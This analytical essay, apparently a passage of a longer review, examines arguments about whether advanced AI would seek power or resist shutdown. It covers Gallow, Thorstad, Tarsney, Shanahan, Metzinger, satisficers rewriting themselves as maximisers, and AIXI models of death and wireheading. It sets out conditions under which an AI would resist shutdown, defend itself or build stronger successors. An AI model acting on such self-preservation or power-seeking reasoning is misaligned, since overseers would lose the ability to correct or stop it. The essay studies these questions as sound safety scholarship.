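The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from random goals in *Instrumental Divergence*, but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He doubts that such an agent must have desires, or that training for a task would leave them unpredictable, but grants both for the sake of argument. He then asks which acts we could still predict. If the agent has n options, he counts an act as favoured when its probability is above 1/n, which is a low bar.

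In his model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and a desire function D gives each world a number. The expected utility of an act A is

Σ D(W) · P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability that the agent gives to world W if it performs A. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well.
- Each world is as likely to be better than that common expectation as it is to be worse by the same amount.
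- Learning the value of one world tells us nothing about the value of any other.

From these conditions he proves that random desires are as likely to favour A over B as B over A, whatever the two acts are. The difference between their expected utilities is

Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] · D(W).

The values are independent and symmetric around their common average. A weighted sum of their deviations from that average is also symmetric around zero, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

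The proof also covers complete plans for a series of decisions, so a plan in which the agent survives is no more likely to beat a plan in which it dies than to lose to it. Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival, improve its intelligence, develop technology or acquire resources.

With three or more acts to choose from, even if each act is equally likely to be better or worse than any other, the acts may not all be equally likely to be the best. Gallow shows that, with n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This result assumes that the agent may care about how it brings about an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For instance, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to turn humanity into computer parts.

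Gallow does find three biases. An agent with random desires tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If the values of worlds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation

σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²).

An act whose result is certain has the full spread σ, while an act that could lead to any of four equally likely worlds has half that spread, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The act with the wider spread is more likely to rank best, and also more likely to rank worst. In his illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

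The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. Keeping them gets it the better of two worlds, while changing them gets it one fixed world. Gallow says it is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, the same as in the tree with k = 2.

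The remaining bias favours acts that lead to more choices. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. On the first day the agent will probably wait, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, and uses Russian roulette to explain why. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most nine rounds and is equally likely to adopt any plan. Only one of its ten plans takes the safe option immediately, so it has a 90% chance of risking its life at least once.

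Like Thorstad, Gallow points out that an agent may not pursue something useful if doing so has drawbacks that are too great. He rejects the reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about what it wants. This qualifies the earlier point that a more capable AI could resist shutdown more easily. Greater ability reduces the time and equipment that resistance takes, but it doesn't reduce any aversion the AI has to deceiving or defying people.

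### Testing Gallow's result on the tree

When Gallow posted a draft on a forum, a reader replied that none of his models included the actions at issue, which put an agent in a better position to act later. The reader imagined an agent that can either change the world in many small steps or spend its first step improving its technology so that every later step achieves more. Even if any two complete sequences of steps were equally likely to suit a random goal, nearly all of the best sequences might begin with improving the technology.

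The tree with k = 9 shows that both claims can be true. As Gallow proved, switching off is as likely to be better as worse than one particular plan, such as staying on and then choosing the fourth outcome. But nine plans begin with staying on, and one of them is the best plan overall 90% of the time. To predict whether an agent will let itself be switched off, we need to know about the first step that those nine plans share, and we can't infer that from the even odds between two complete plans.

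The reader is therefore right that Gallow's theorem doesn't support even odds as a general conclusion about survival. The theorem is sound, and the bias towards further choices that he describes already includes the result of the tree. His Russian roulette example still shows that survival and having more choices don't always go together. If people would keep an agent running in a sealed box where it could do only one thing, then k = 1 and staying on has no advantage.

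Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified work against each other. More plans begin by gaining power, but those plans also tend to have less predictable results, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. For a rough comparison using the tree, suppose that values follow a bell curve, that switching off has a certain result, and that each of the nine plans for staying on has four equally likely outcomes of its own. The share of goals that favour staying on then falls from 90% to about 76%. With a hundred outcomes for each plan, it falls to about 56%. It cannot fall below 50%, because the best of nine plans is at least as good as any particular one.

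The result changes if the agent can choose between two certain endings before it switches off. If the results of staying on are also certain, about 82% of goals (9/11) favour staying on. If each plan for staying on could lead to any of a hundred outcomes, only about 31% do. Unpredictability can therefore make most goals favour switching off, even when staying on offers more choices. It matters less if the agent can correct its course as events unfold, because it then doesn't have to accept whatever its first plan brings.

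### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics of Turner and colleagues' theorems, but he denies that the theorems support the fear of catastrophe. His objections to the informal argument apply here too, since showing that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown falls far short of showing that they would disempower humanity. This gap matters a great deal for predictions of extinction, but less for the narrower question of whether an AI would protect itself, which the theorems address directly.

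Thorstad raises a different objection, which does bear on that question. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in all of them it does something harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. In terms of the tree, this increases m from 1 to 91.

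Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, and they can't use the fact that shutdown is only one state to infer that agents will avoid it. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could make such agents harmless by telling them about it.

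The first reply is the better one. It requires the defenders to show that staying on offers more outcomes that the agent would value differently, and merely listing more states doesn't show this. The second reply has a flaw that Thorstad doesn't discuss. In his model, nobody can interrupt an agent that has entered Dreamland, but a real AI that counted sheep would still need computers and electricity, and it could have a reason to defend these if people might turn them off.

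Thorstad also questions whether the permutations matter. An agent acts on the goals it has, not on those it would have if its rewards were shuffled. Counting permutations is relevant only if designers could easily have produced the shuffled goals instead, and showing that requires an argument about how designers work. He gives the example of a person who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among these four acts would favour something other than helping her, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to hurt her.

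The comparison is persuasive for an agent we already know to be fairly decent, but we don't know that about an AI if training leaves its goals to chance. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes up this point by asking how badly misaligned an AI would have to be to disempower humanity. An AI that was slightly too keen on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but pose no threat. He argues that ordinary failures of training don't show that AIs will be misaligned badly enough to disempower us.

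### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He agrees that the existing theorems rest on special assumptions, such as rewards that add up over time or a universe divided into regions. In his more general model, an agent that maximises expected utility faces a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes, and the agent's utility function is random. It can follow any probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping their values doesn't change the probabilities, and that rules out no utility function in advance.

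Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that this may be of limited use for prediction. Without information about an agent's goals, we can't always say which of two options gives it more power. The agents without a choice described at the start of this section are an example. Some wanted one particular outcome and others dreaded one. A distribution made up mostly of either kind could treat all ten outcomes alike, but staying on would usually be better under one distribution and usually worse under the other.

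Tarsney finds the prediction more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The tree suggests a reason. If staying on gives an agent access to every possible outcome, including the one that switching off would produce, then staying on serves every goal at least as well as switching off, apart from any downsides of staying on itself. The mathematics is therefore most favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares in the case that worries them, a superintelligence that could take over. It is much less informative about a system that would have few options either way. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because it isn't clear that such agents will be difficult to align.

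### What counts as an outcome, and which goals are likely

All of these counts depend on how one divides the possible outcomes. If "off" is one outcome and nine different futures follow from staying on, 90% of random goals favour survival. If one also distinguishes nine things that the agent could leave behind when it stops, the figure falls to 50%, although the agent's situation is the same. Defenders can reply that a superintelligence could bring about far more outcomes in a thousand years than in its last minute. That is plausible for goals that concern the wider world, but less so for a goal that concerns only the present task, because most differences between those later outcomes would be irrelevant to that goal.

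Giving each outcome an independent value causes a related problem. Readers of Gallow's draft pointed out that two futures that differ only in a trivial detail should have almost the same value. If an agent values all nine futures identically, they count as one, and the figure in the tree falls from 90% to 50%.

Assuming independence also ignores any attitude the agent has to its own existence, which would raise or lower the value of all nine futures together. Without such an attitude, 90% of goals favour staying on. Suppose instead that training gives an AI this attitude at random, with a wish to exist as likely as a wish not to. If the values follow a bell curve, the figure falls to about 68% when the attitude typically varies three times as much as the values of the separate outcomes, and to about 56% when it varies ten times as much. In this model, contrary to what the objection from indifference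 suggests, an AI that places no final value on itself is more likely to have a reason to survive than one with strong but random feelings about existing.

All these figures also assume that each outcome is equally likely to be the one the AI wants. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. If half of the systems that training produced preferred the off outcome to all others, and the rest had random goals, only 45% would favour staying on in the tree with k = 9. Counting arbitrary goals can't show whether real training comes anywhere near that.

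## Philosophical cases for a mind that seeks stillness or withdraws

Some philosophers have suggested reasons why an advanced mind in particular might lose interest in surviving or in changing the world. Counting arbitrary goals leaves these reasons out. AI researchers have also discussed a simpler possibility, an AI that does a modest amount of work and then stops.

Such a mind would make people safe only if its quiet state lasted and it could stay in that state without seizing energy or fighting anyone who might disturb it. Training would also have to produce a mind of this kind.

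### Shanahan's stages of reflection

Murray Shanahan is a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, asks what an AI would be like if its mind were better than ours in kind, and not just faster or larger. "Satori" is the Zen Buddhist word for awakening, and the "singularity" is a hypothetical runaway process in which AIs design ever better AIs. He describes four conditions that a mind can be in:

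- **Non-reflective.** Human infants and many animals cannot tell how things seem from how they are.
- **Pre-reflective.** A rational creature can investigate the world and knows that it can be wrong. It has a story about its past, plans for its future and a fear of its own extinction.
- **Reflective.** Some rational creatures go on to wonder whether everything they perceive is an illusion, as Descartes did. The only thing they can't doubt is their own thinking, so they come to see themselves as self-contained subjects cut off from the world.
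- **Post-reflective.** A creature in this condition has worked through the puzzles that follow from that picture, such as how mind relates to matter, and has let go of them.

Shanahan takes the idea of letting go from the later writings of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, which he reads as an attempt to change people's attitude to metaphysical questions without answering them. He finds a parallel in a Buddhist text where an ascetic asks ten such questions and the Buddha declines all ten.

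A post-reflective mind would see no metaphysical boundary between itself and the world. Without a bounded self, Shanahan writes, "questions of personal survival lose their significance." He gives the example of someone offered the chance to upload her mind to a computer. She wants to know whether she would survive, and feels there must be a fact of the matter. A post-reflective person would no longer assume there is one.

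The post-reflective condition is far from stillness, since Shanahan describes it as a return to everyday life, in which people still have to eat, sleep and earn a living. He also says that it removes only the metaphysical idea of a self, leaving the practical ability to tell oneself from others. A post-reflective AI could therefore still know which computers it runs on, and that its work would stop if someone switched them off. Shanahan gives a reason to expect final indifference to survival, but none to expect full indifference.

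Shanahan's main human example is Thích Quảng Đức, a Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in protest at religious oppression in South Vietnam. Shanahan sees a disregard for personal survival in the monk's composure, though he adds that a martyr who believes in rebirth still holds on to a self. But the monk cared enough about an aim in the world to die for it. An AI with as little fear of death could care just as much about its aims, and surviving might serve them better than dying.

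### Minds that split and merge

Evolution built concern for a continuing self into human brains, so Shanahan thinks that few people, if any, have truly reached the post-reflective condition. An AI need not share that concern. To imagine a mind without it, he borrows the philosopher John Campbell's example of a creature that often splits in two, like an amoeba, and merges with others. Each half of a split inherits the original's whole psychology, and each merger keeps as much as possible of both lives. Campbell argued that creatures with such histories could not have thoughts about "I".

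Shanahan doubts that a creature could think clearly with so many interruptions, so he gives his version stable periods between splits and mergers, long enough for a connected train of thought. These creatures could do science together, and they could wonder whether the world was an illusion. They would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think". Shanahan suggests that a society of AIs could work like this, since memories are easier to copy, divide and join in software.

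The thought experiment makes it plausible that such an AI would not care about process survival or copy survival, because no particular process or copy lasts long enough to matter. But if the creatures share a goal, each has a reason to care about goal survival and ensure that some of them keep pursuing it, even if none of them minds which. Bostrom's point about software that can duplicate itself applies to them too.

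### The "only path" through the space of minds

Shanahan makes a further claim that would matter a great deal if it were true. He argues that a sufficiently sophisticated mind has a reason to become post-reflective, whatever it started out wanting:

1. Open-ended creativity may require a great many parallel processes that compete and cooperate, and an organisation that focuses them on one problem.
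2. A system organised in this way has a unity of purpose, so other things can thwart that purpose or threaten the system's integrity.
3. It is natural to call such a system conscious and capable of suffering.
4. Any conscious being acts to relieve its suffering, and a reflective one can hope to be free of suffering altogether.
5. If it understands the post-reflective condition, it will want to bring that condition about.

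Shanahan concludes that the only path through the space of possible minds runs from pre-reflective to reflective to post-reflective. In his account, the architecture that high intelligence requires also brings suffering, which gives the AI a motive to change. The orthogonality thesis would have to allow this kind of exception if intelligence were to make an AI stop striving.

The argument has gaps at nearly every step. Shanahan offers the first step only as plausible, and the third depends on a disputed view of consciousness. Even if the AI does suffer when something thwarts its purpose, it could end the suffering by removing the obstacle. An AI that suffers from a shortage of paperclips could make more or stop wanting them, and Shanahan doesn't explain why it would choose to stop wanting them.

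If he is right, though, the singularity might stop almost as soon as it started. He sees no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to want to procreate or modify itself. If every AI whose mind qualitatively surpassed ours were post-reflective, and none built a successor, there would be no chain of ever more capable machines. In a footnote, he speculates that such beings might not want to colonise other worlds either.

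Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, say in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost anything one might want. Their reasoning applies to any AI with unfinished aims, so Shanahan would have to show that the post-reflective AI has no aims that greater intelligence would serve, and he doesn't.

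An AI might also hold back for a less exotic reason, which is to protect its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) questions the assumption that capable AIs will naturally try to improve themselves. He suggests that an AI that builds a successor or rewrites itself risks creating a system that doesn't share its goals. The new system would then want to keep its own goals, so the change would be hard to undo. An AI might avoid this risk if it could read a system's goals from its inner workings, so a technical advance could end this kind of restraint. In the meantime, the AI could still pursue alien goals energetically.

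### How far Shanahan's argument reaches

Shanahan acknowledges that people could still create any number of powerful and destructive AIs that never get past the pre-reflective or reflective stage. He also distinguishes intelligence from power. A stupid system could do enormous damage by releasing self-replicating machines that turn carbon into paperclips, and his argument does not apply to it. These exceptions seriously limit what the argument implies about human extinction, because one such system might be enough to cause it.

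The change also isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence. An AI of human-level ability might become post-reflective, and one far beyond human ability might appear before any AI had become post-reflective. Shanahan says he isn't making empirical predictions, and he doubts we have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

Shanahan was responding to an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, a joint reply to his commentators, Chalmers finds it striking that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself favours. Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, and he jokes that by the same reasoning far more advanced AIs "will certainly be dualists". He thinks they would more likely have philosophical insights that nobody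 has anticipated.

The joke shows how much Shanahan's view depends on his own philosophy. A reader who thinks the self is real, or that Wittgenstein was wrong about metaphysics, has little reason to expect greater intelligence to lead where Shanahan says. The joke doesn't refute him, since his view could be correct even though he likes it.

Shanahan has not claimed much more for the article since. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness* (2025), he calls it a "very speculative, slightly bonkers, crazy paper". He said he had been thinking about the Buddha and whether people could build something "less hampered by its own ego".

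Popular versions of the idea go further than he did. A forum essay, *Why does the road to AGI lead to a temple*, says that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level ability, would quietly cut its own power supply once it was truly awakened. A reader objected that the essay tried to persuade people with assertions it didn't explain. A mind that no longer cared about its survival would have no more reason to switch itself off than to stay on, so it would need some other aim that switching off would serve.

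### A benevolent AI that judges existence to be bad

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes such an aim in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). He imagines a superintelligence that respects human interests and values, and that people recognise as a better moral reasoner than they are. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, so people should not have children. The AI arrives at this view in several steps.

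First the AI studies conscious creatures and finds that their lives contain much more suffering and frustration than they realise, and are almost always negative on balance. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, and that people already sense this, because they think it more important to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. It concludes that people's deepest values put reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it judges that non-existence is best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

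Metzinger says people can't accept this conclusion because of what he calls existence bias. Evolution made us do almost anything to prolong our own existence, even when reason counts against it. The AI has no such bias. He writes that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or no positive reason to continue.

This AI has no attachment to its own life, as the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares would want, and its makers succeeded in making it care about people. Yet it would still like humanity to come to an end. Lacking a wish to survive does not by itself make a mind harmless, because what it wants for the world can still threaten people.

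Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and says its main empirical premise may be false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might make human lives worth living on balance, perhaps with the AI's help. He also notes that anti-natalists want people to stop having children so that humanity ends peacefully, and that they generally don't call for killing anyone. His story stops when the AI "decides to act benevolently", and he leaves open what it does next.

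Metzinger expects that humanity would immediately declare war on such an AI. In the break-even model, its goal would be unfinished and highly valuable (V is large), its chance of being stopped would be high (p is large), and no human successor would continue its work (s is close to 0). The AI would therefore have a strong reason to protect itself, even though it would gladly switch itself off once the work was done. The work might also take a very long time because, as Metzinger points out, wild animals would still suffer even if every human became enlightened.

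In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor, a researcher who works on reducing suffering, objects that the scenario leaves out the decisive step. Gloor argues that there is no single correct way to teach an AI ethics. An AI that infers values from people's choices would never conclude that their wish to live is a bias, because people choose to go on living. If it instead works out what better-informed and more consistent versions of people would want, it might reach that conclusion, depending on how its makers tell it to resolve conflicts within a person's values.

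Gloor's objection makes the scenario less likely, but it does not make AIs that lack existence bias safer in general. If the conclusion depends on how the makers specify ethics, the danger lies in the AI's final goals, and removing its attachment to life would not correct a mistake in those goals.

### Laziness and its cure

An AI could limit what it does without enlightenment or a theory of suffering. A satisficer, which accepts a result that is good enough, seems unlikely to conquer the world just to make it slightly more certain that a cup of coffee gets made.

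In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a very lazy person might eagerly take an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and give it all the work. An AI that didn't especially dislike work might do the same if building the helper were just as easy as doing the job. It might also "cure" its own laziness if that took little effort. They say that satisficing AIs are not "a stable equilibrium".

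*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* distinguishes laziness from being easily satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who claim to have no great ambitions whether they would accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Someone who avoids effort may still want large changes, and the same small effort achieves more as an agent becomes more capable.

Stuart Armstrong gave an earlier and more formal version in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once the expected value of its score U reaches a target. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected U, so replacing a satisficer with a maximiser yields an expected score at least as high. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target.

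A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and receive ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game begins.

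Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains the general weakness of satisficers, agents that accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success will also accept one with a 99.999999% chance, however drastic the plan. It approves of its own way of thinking but also of other ways, so nothing keeps it a satisficer.

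### When the lazy AI does the job itself

These arguments establish that a lazy AI would be willing to build a harder worker, which is weaker than saying that it would do so. That depends on what the helper costs. Suppose each task takes the AI an effort of e, building a helper takes h, and supervising the helper takes r per task. With n tasks to do, the helper saves effort if

h + nr < ne, or n > h/(e − r).

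With e = 10, r = 1 and h = 200, building the helper saves effort only if the AI has 23 or more tasks. For a single errand, the lazy AI would use 10 units of effort by doing it itself and 201 by building something else to do it, so the reply from Yudkowsky and Soares fails in that case. Their reply is strongest against an AI with an assignment that never ends.

Greater ability doesn't necessarily change this. If a more capable AI does everything with a tenth of the effort, then e, r and h all shrink together and the threshold is still 23 tasks. The threshold falls only if the effort of building a mind shrinks faster than the effort of doing the tasks. That could well happen with software. If the AI can make a hard-working copy of itself by changing one setting, so that h falls to 5 while e and r stay the same, the helper makes up for the effort of creating it on the first task.

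The risk Salib describes also counts against building a helper. Suppose a satisficer wants at least a 95% chance of success and has a 97% chance if it does the work itself. If a more skilful helper has a 10% chance of having the wrong goals, and would then fail, it succeeds at most 90% of the time, so the satisficer would reject it. But if the AI's own chance were only 80% and a trustworthy helper's were 96%, building the helper would be the acceptable choice, as rewriting herself was for Sally. A satisficer is therefore more dangerous when people set it a target that it can't reach through its own modest efforts.

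Readers of Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might prefer making modest requests to taking over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition and might fail. But they also suggested that a helper built to gather resources might keep going after the satisficer had met its goal, and that the satisficer would have no reason to stop it unless that goal covered what happened afterwards.

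The discussion also used ordinary decision theory to describe how an AI might withdraw. Suppose a satisficer must never let its estimate of success fall below the target. Once it reaches the target, it could blind itself or turn itself off so that no new evidence could lower the estimate. This resembles wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Whether the AI's withdrawal protects anyone depends on what it did to reach the target.

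Designers could try to forbid an agent from overshooting its target. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, considers an agent that wants its expected score to fall within a range, say between 4 and 6. Becoming a maximiser would take its expected score out of that range, so it has a reason not to become one. But this design still allows dangerous plans. The agent could toss a coin between an extreme plan that scores 10 and a useless one that scores 0, which gives an expected score of 5.

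Arbital presents a quantiliser, which picks at random from, for example, the best 1% of outcomes, as more promising. Unlike a satisficer, it isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximiser. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes later work on agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. Another Arbital entry, *Task (AI goal)*, warns that a limited main goal is not enough if any process inside the AI pushes something, such as memory efficiency, as far as possible. Stable restraint therefore looks like a design problem that has been only partly solved.

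### Energy and protection

A quiet AI may still need things that people control, depending largely on whether it wants to have nothing left to do or wants to go on resting. An AI that has finished its only task can lose its power supply without losing anything it values. An AI that wants a thousand years of undisturbed contemplation, like Thorstad's sheep-counting agents, needs computers and electricity throughout. For this second AI, V in the break-even model is the value of all its future rest, and s is zero if no one else's rest can substitute for its own.

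Contemplation might need very little electricity, so such an AI wouldn't have to strip the Earth for fuel. Its need for protection is harder to limit. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues against the hope that an AI would leave us alone, on the grounds that people could build a rival superintelligence and that dismantling people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. This reasoning applies to an AI that wants to rest for a very long time, since a rival could take its computers, but not to an AI with no aims left, because a rival could take nothing it values.

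The AIs in these proposals would therefore have different reasons to defend themselves. Shanahan's post-reflective AI would not do so out of metaphysical attachment to itself, but he says too little about its remaining aims to tell whether it would defend those. Metzinger's AI would need protection most, because people would attack it. A lazy AI would count self-defence as work, which raises the cost of resistance (c in the model), although it might again find it easier to build a guard. Even a shutdown-seeking AI, whose only final goal is to be switched off, might care whether people could later switch it on again.

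### Why training would lead there

Present methods wouldn't obviously produce any of these minds. Shanahan's AI would need to be capable of suffering, reflect on its own condition and then change its attitude to itself, and engineers don't reward any of that. The essay about the temple says that training on human feedback teaches models to desire reward. If that is right, it counts against the hope the essay expresses that the same line of development ends in freedom from desire. Metzinger's AI requires its makers to succeed in giving it benevolent values, so critics who start from uncontrolled training can't simply assume such an AI.

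Yudkowsky and Soares expect the commercial pressure for persistent agents to work against laziness too. If a large international project penalised an AI in training for trying too hard, they expect the result would be only a "surface patch" that would not last as the AI grew and changed itself. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler plan than pushing it a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but it is a prediction about systems that nobody has built.

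Training would also tend to remove a tendency toward stillness that arose by accident, because an inactive model would complete no tasks and score badly. If a model became inactive after release, the company would probably retrain or replace it. Language models sometimes produce calm or spiritual talk together, but this doesn't make them inactive, since a model can talk that way in one conversation and finish its work in the next. A superintelligence that withdrew for good would probably have to do so late, after years of useful activity and once people could no longer change it.

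The commercial argument is weaker against an AI that stops when it has done enough. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight wants one booking, and computing time costs money, so companies have reasons to reward stopping once a task is done. But they also want the assistant to start on the next request and, increasingly, to take on long projects, where it would stop much later.

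## Mathematical models of how agents treat their own end

An agent that only adds up expected rewards can strongly prefer to continue or to end, even though it has no attachment to itself and no wish for rest. Several researchers have worked out this preference for idealised agents and found that a small change in how designers set up the rewards can reverse it.

### Reward maximisers and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, an agent repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a number called a reward. An ideal reward maximiser always picks the action with the largest expected total of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. A system trained by reinforcement learning need not reason this way, but researchers can prove things about the ideal maximiser.

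AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is the extreme case. It isn't given a description of its world, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then calculates which course of action has the highest expected reward across all these possible worlds. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as the product of a theory that aims to define intelligence formally, without using human minds as the standard.

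No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. But AIXI is well suited to the dispute over indifference because it is as capable as an agent could be and values only reward, so it places no intrinsic value on its own existence.

### Death as an absence of reward

The probabilities of all possible next observations normally add up to 1. AIXI's can add up to less, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent estimates a 3% chance that it will observe and do nothing more.

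"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent built to maximize its expected total reward acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program the zero, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the total. Death therefore looks bad to the agent only if it expects more than zero total reward from staying alive.

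Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of 0.2 at each. Living is worth 2 and dying is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. Now suppose its designers subtract 1 from every reward. Living is now worth −8 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change how an agent ranks its options. In an ordinary model, death is one of the states that carry a reward, so the subtraction applies to it too. If 1 is subtracted at each step, the total for ten steps of being dead falls from 0 to −10, and living is still better by 2. AIXI's model has no reward after death, so the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive.

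| Reward per step while alive | Value of ten more steps | Value of death in AIXI's model | Value of death in an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (after subtracting 0.2) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −0.8 (after subtracting 1) | −8 | 0 | −10 |

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows how its environment works and has at least one option whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. The second result doesn't cover mixed rewards. An agent that expected four steps with a reward of −0.5 each, followed by six with a reward of 1 each, would expect a total of 4, so it would stay alive through the first four steps.

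None of the agents in the table values its existence for its own sake, but in AIXI's model only the middle one is fully indifferent to dying. That indifference requires an exact balance, since a slightly higher reward would make the agent prefer survival and a slightly lower one would make it prefer death. Near the balance, though, the preference is weak. An agent that expected a reward of 0.01 per step would lose only 0.1 by dying, so it would not resist if resisting reduced its expected reward by more than that.

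Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device. An AI with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to state a condition that the AI must not violate and that a clever AI might get round. But they warn that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

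### An agent cannot learn from its own death

AIXI has to learn how its environment works, but it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two worlds that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step and the other carries none. After it survives twenty steps, the probability it assigns to the risky world has fallen from 50% to about 11%. It may still be in the risky world and have survived by luck, but it never observes the histories in which it died.

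Martin and colleagues prove that, on the course of action AIXI actually follows, its estimate of its chance of dying shrinks towards zero even if the true chance doesn't. This doesn't make it reckless about everything, because it can go on believing that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

AIXI would come to neglect dangers it had survived many times, such as an off switch that nobody had yet pressed, but would still avoid a new and obvious one. In the break-even model, where an agent resists shutdown if c < pV(1 − s), this neglect amounts to underestimating p, the chance of shutdown. People could hardly rely on a real system to make the same mistake, because it might notice that its predecessors had all been taken out of service.

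### Agents that control their own rewards

A reward maximiser might also wirehead, meaning that it gives itself the reward without doing the work. The term refers back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner rewarded rats by electrically stimulating their brains. Wireheading seems like it could produce the quiet, satisfied AI that some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models agents that have a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent change its own inputs in any way. The paper compares four agents, all patterned on AIXI but with different aims. The agents cannot die in the first stage, but in the second the environment can rewrite an agent's program, which may leave it unable to pursue its aim.

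| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | What changes once it can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum | It acts like an agent whose only task is to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Yes, to fake those observations | It may look for safety first, depending on the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own inputs | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence | It acts much like a survival agent but blinds itself to the world |
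| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box teaches it nothing | It protects itself so that it can go on learning |

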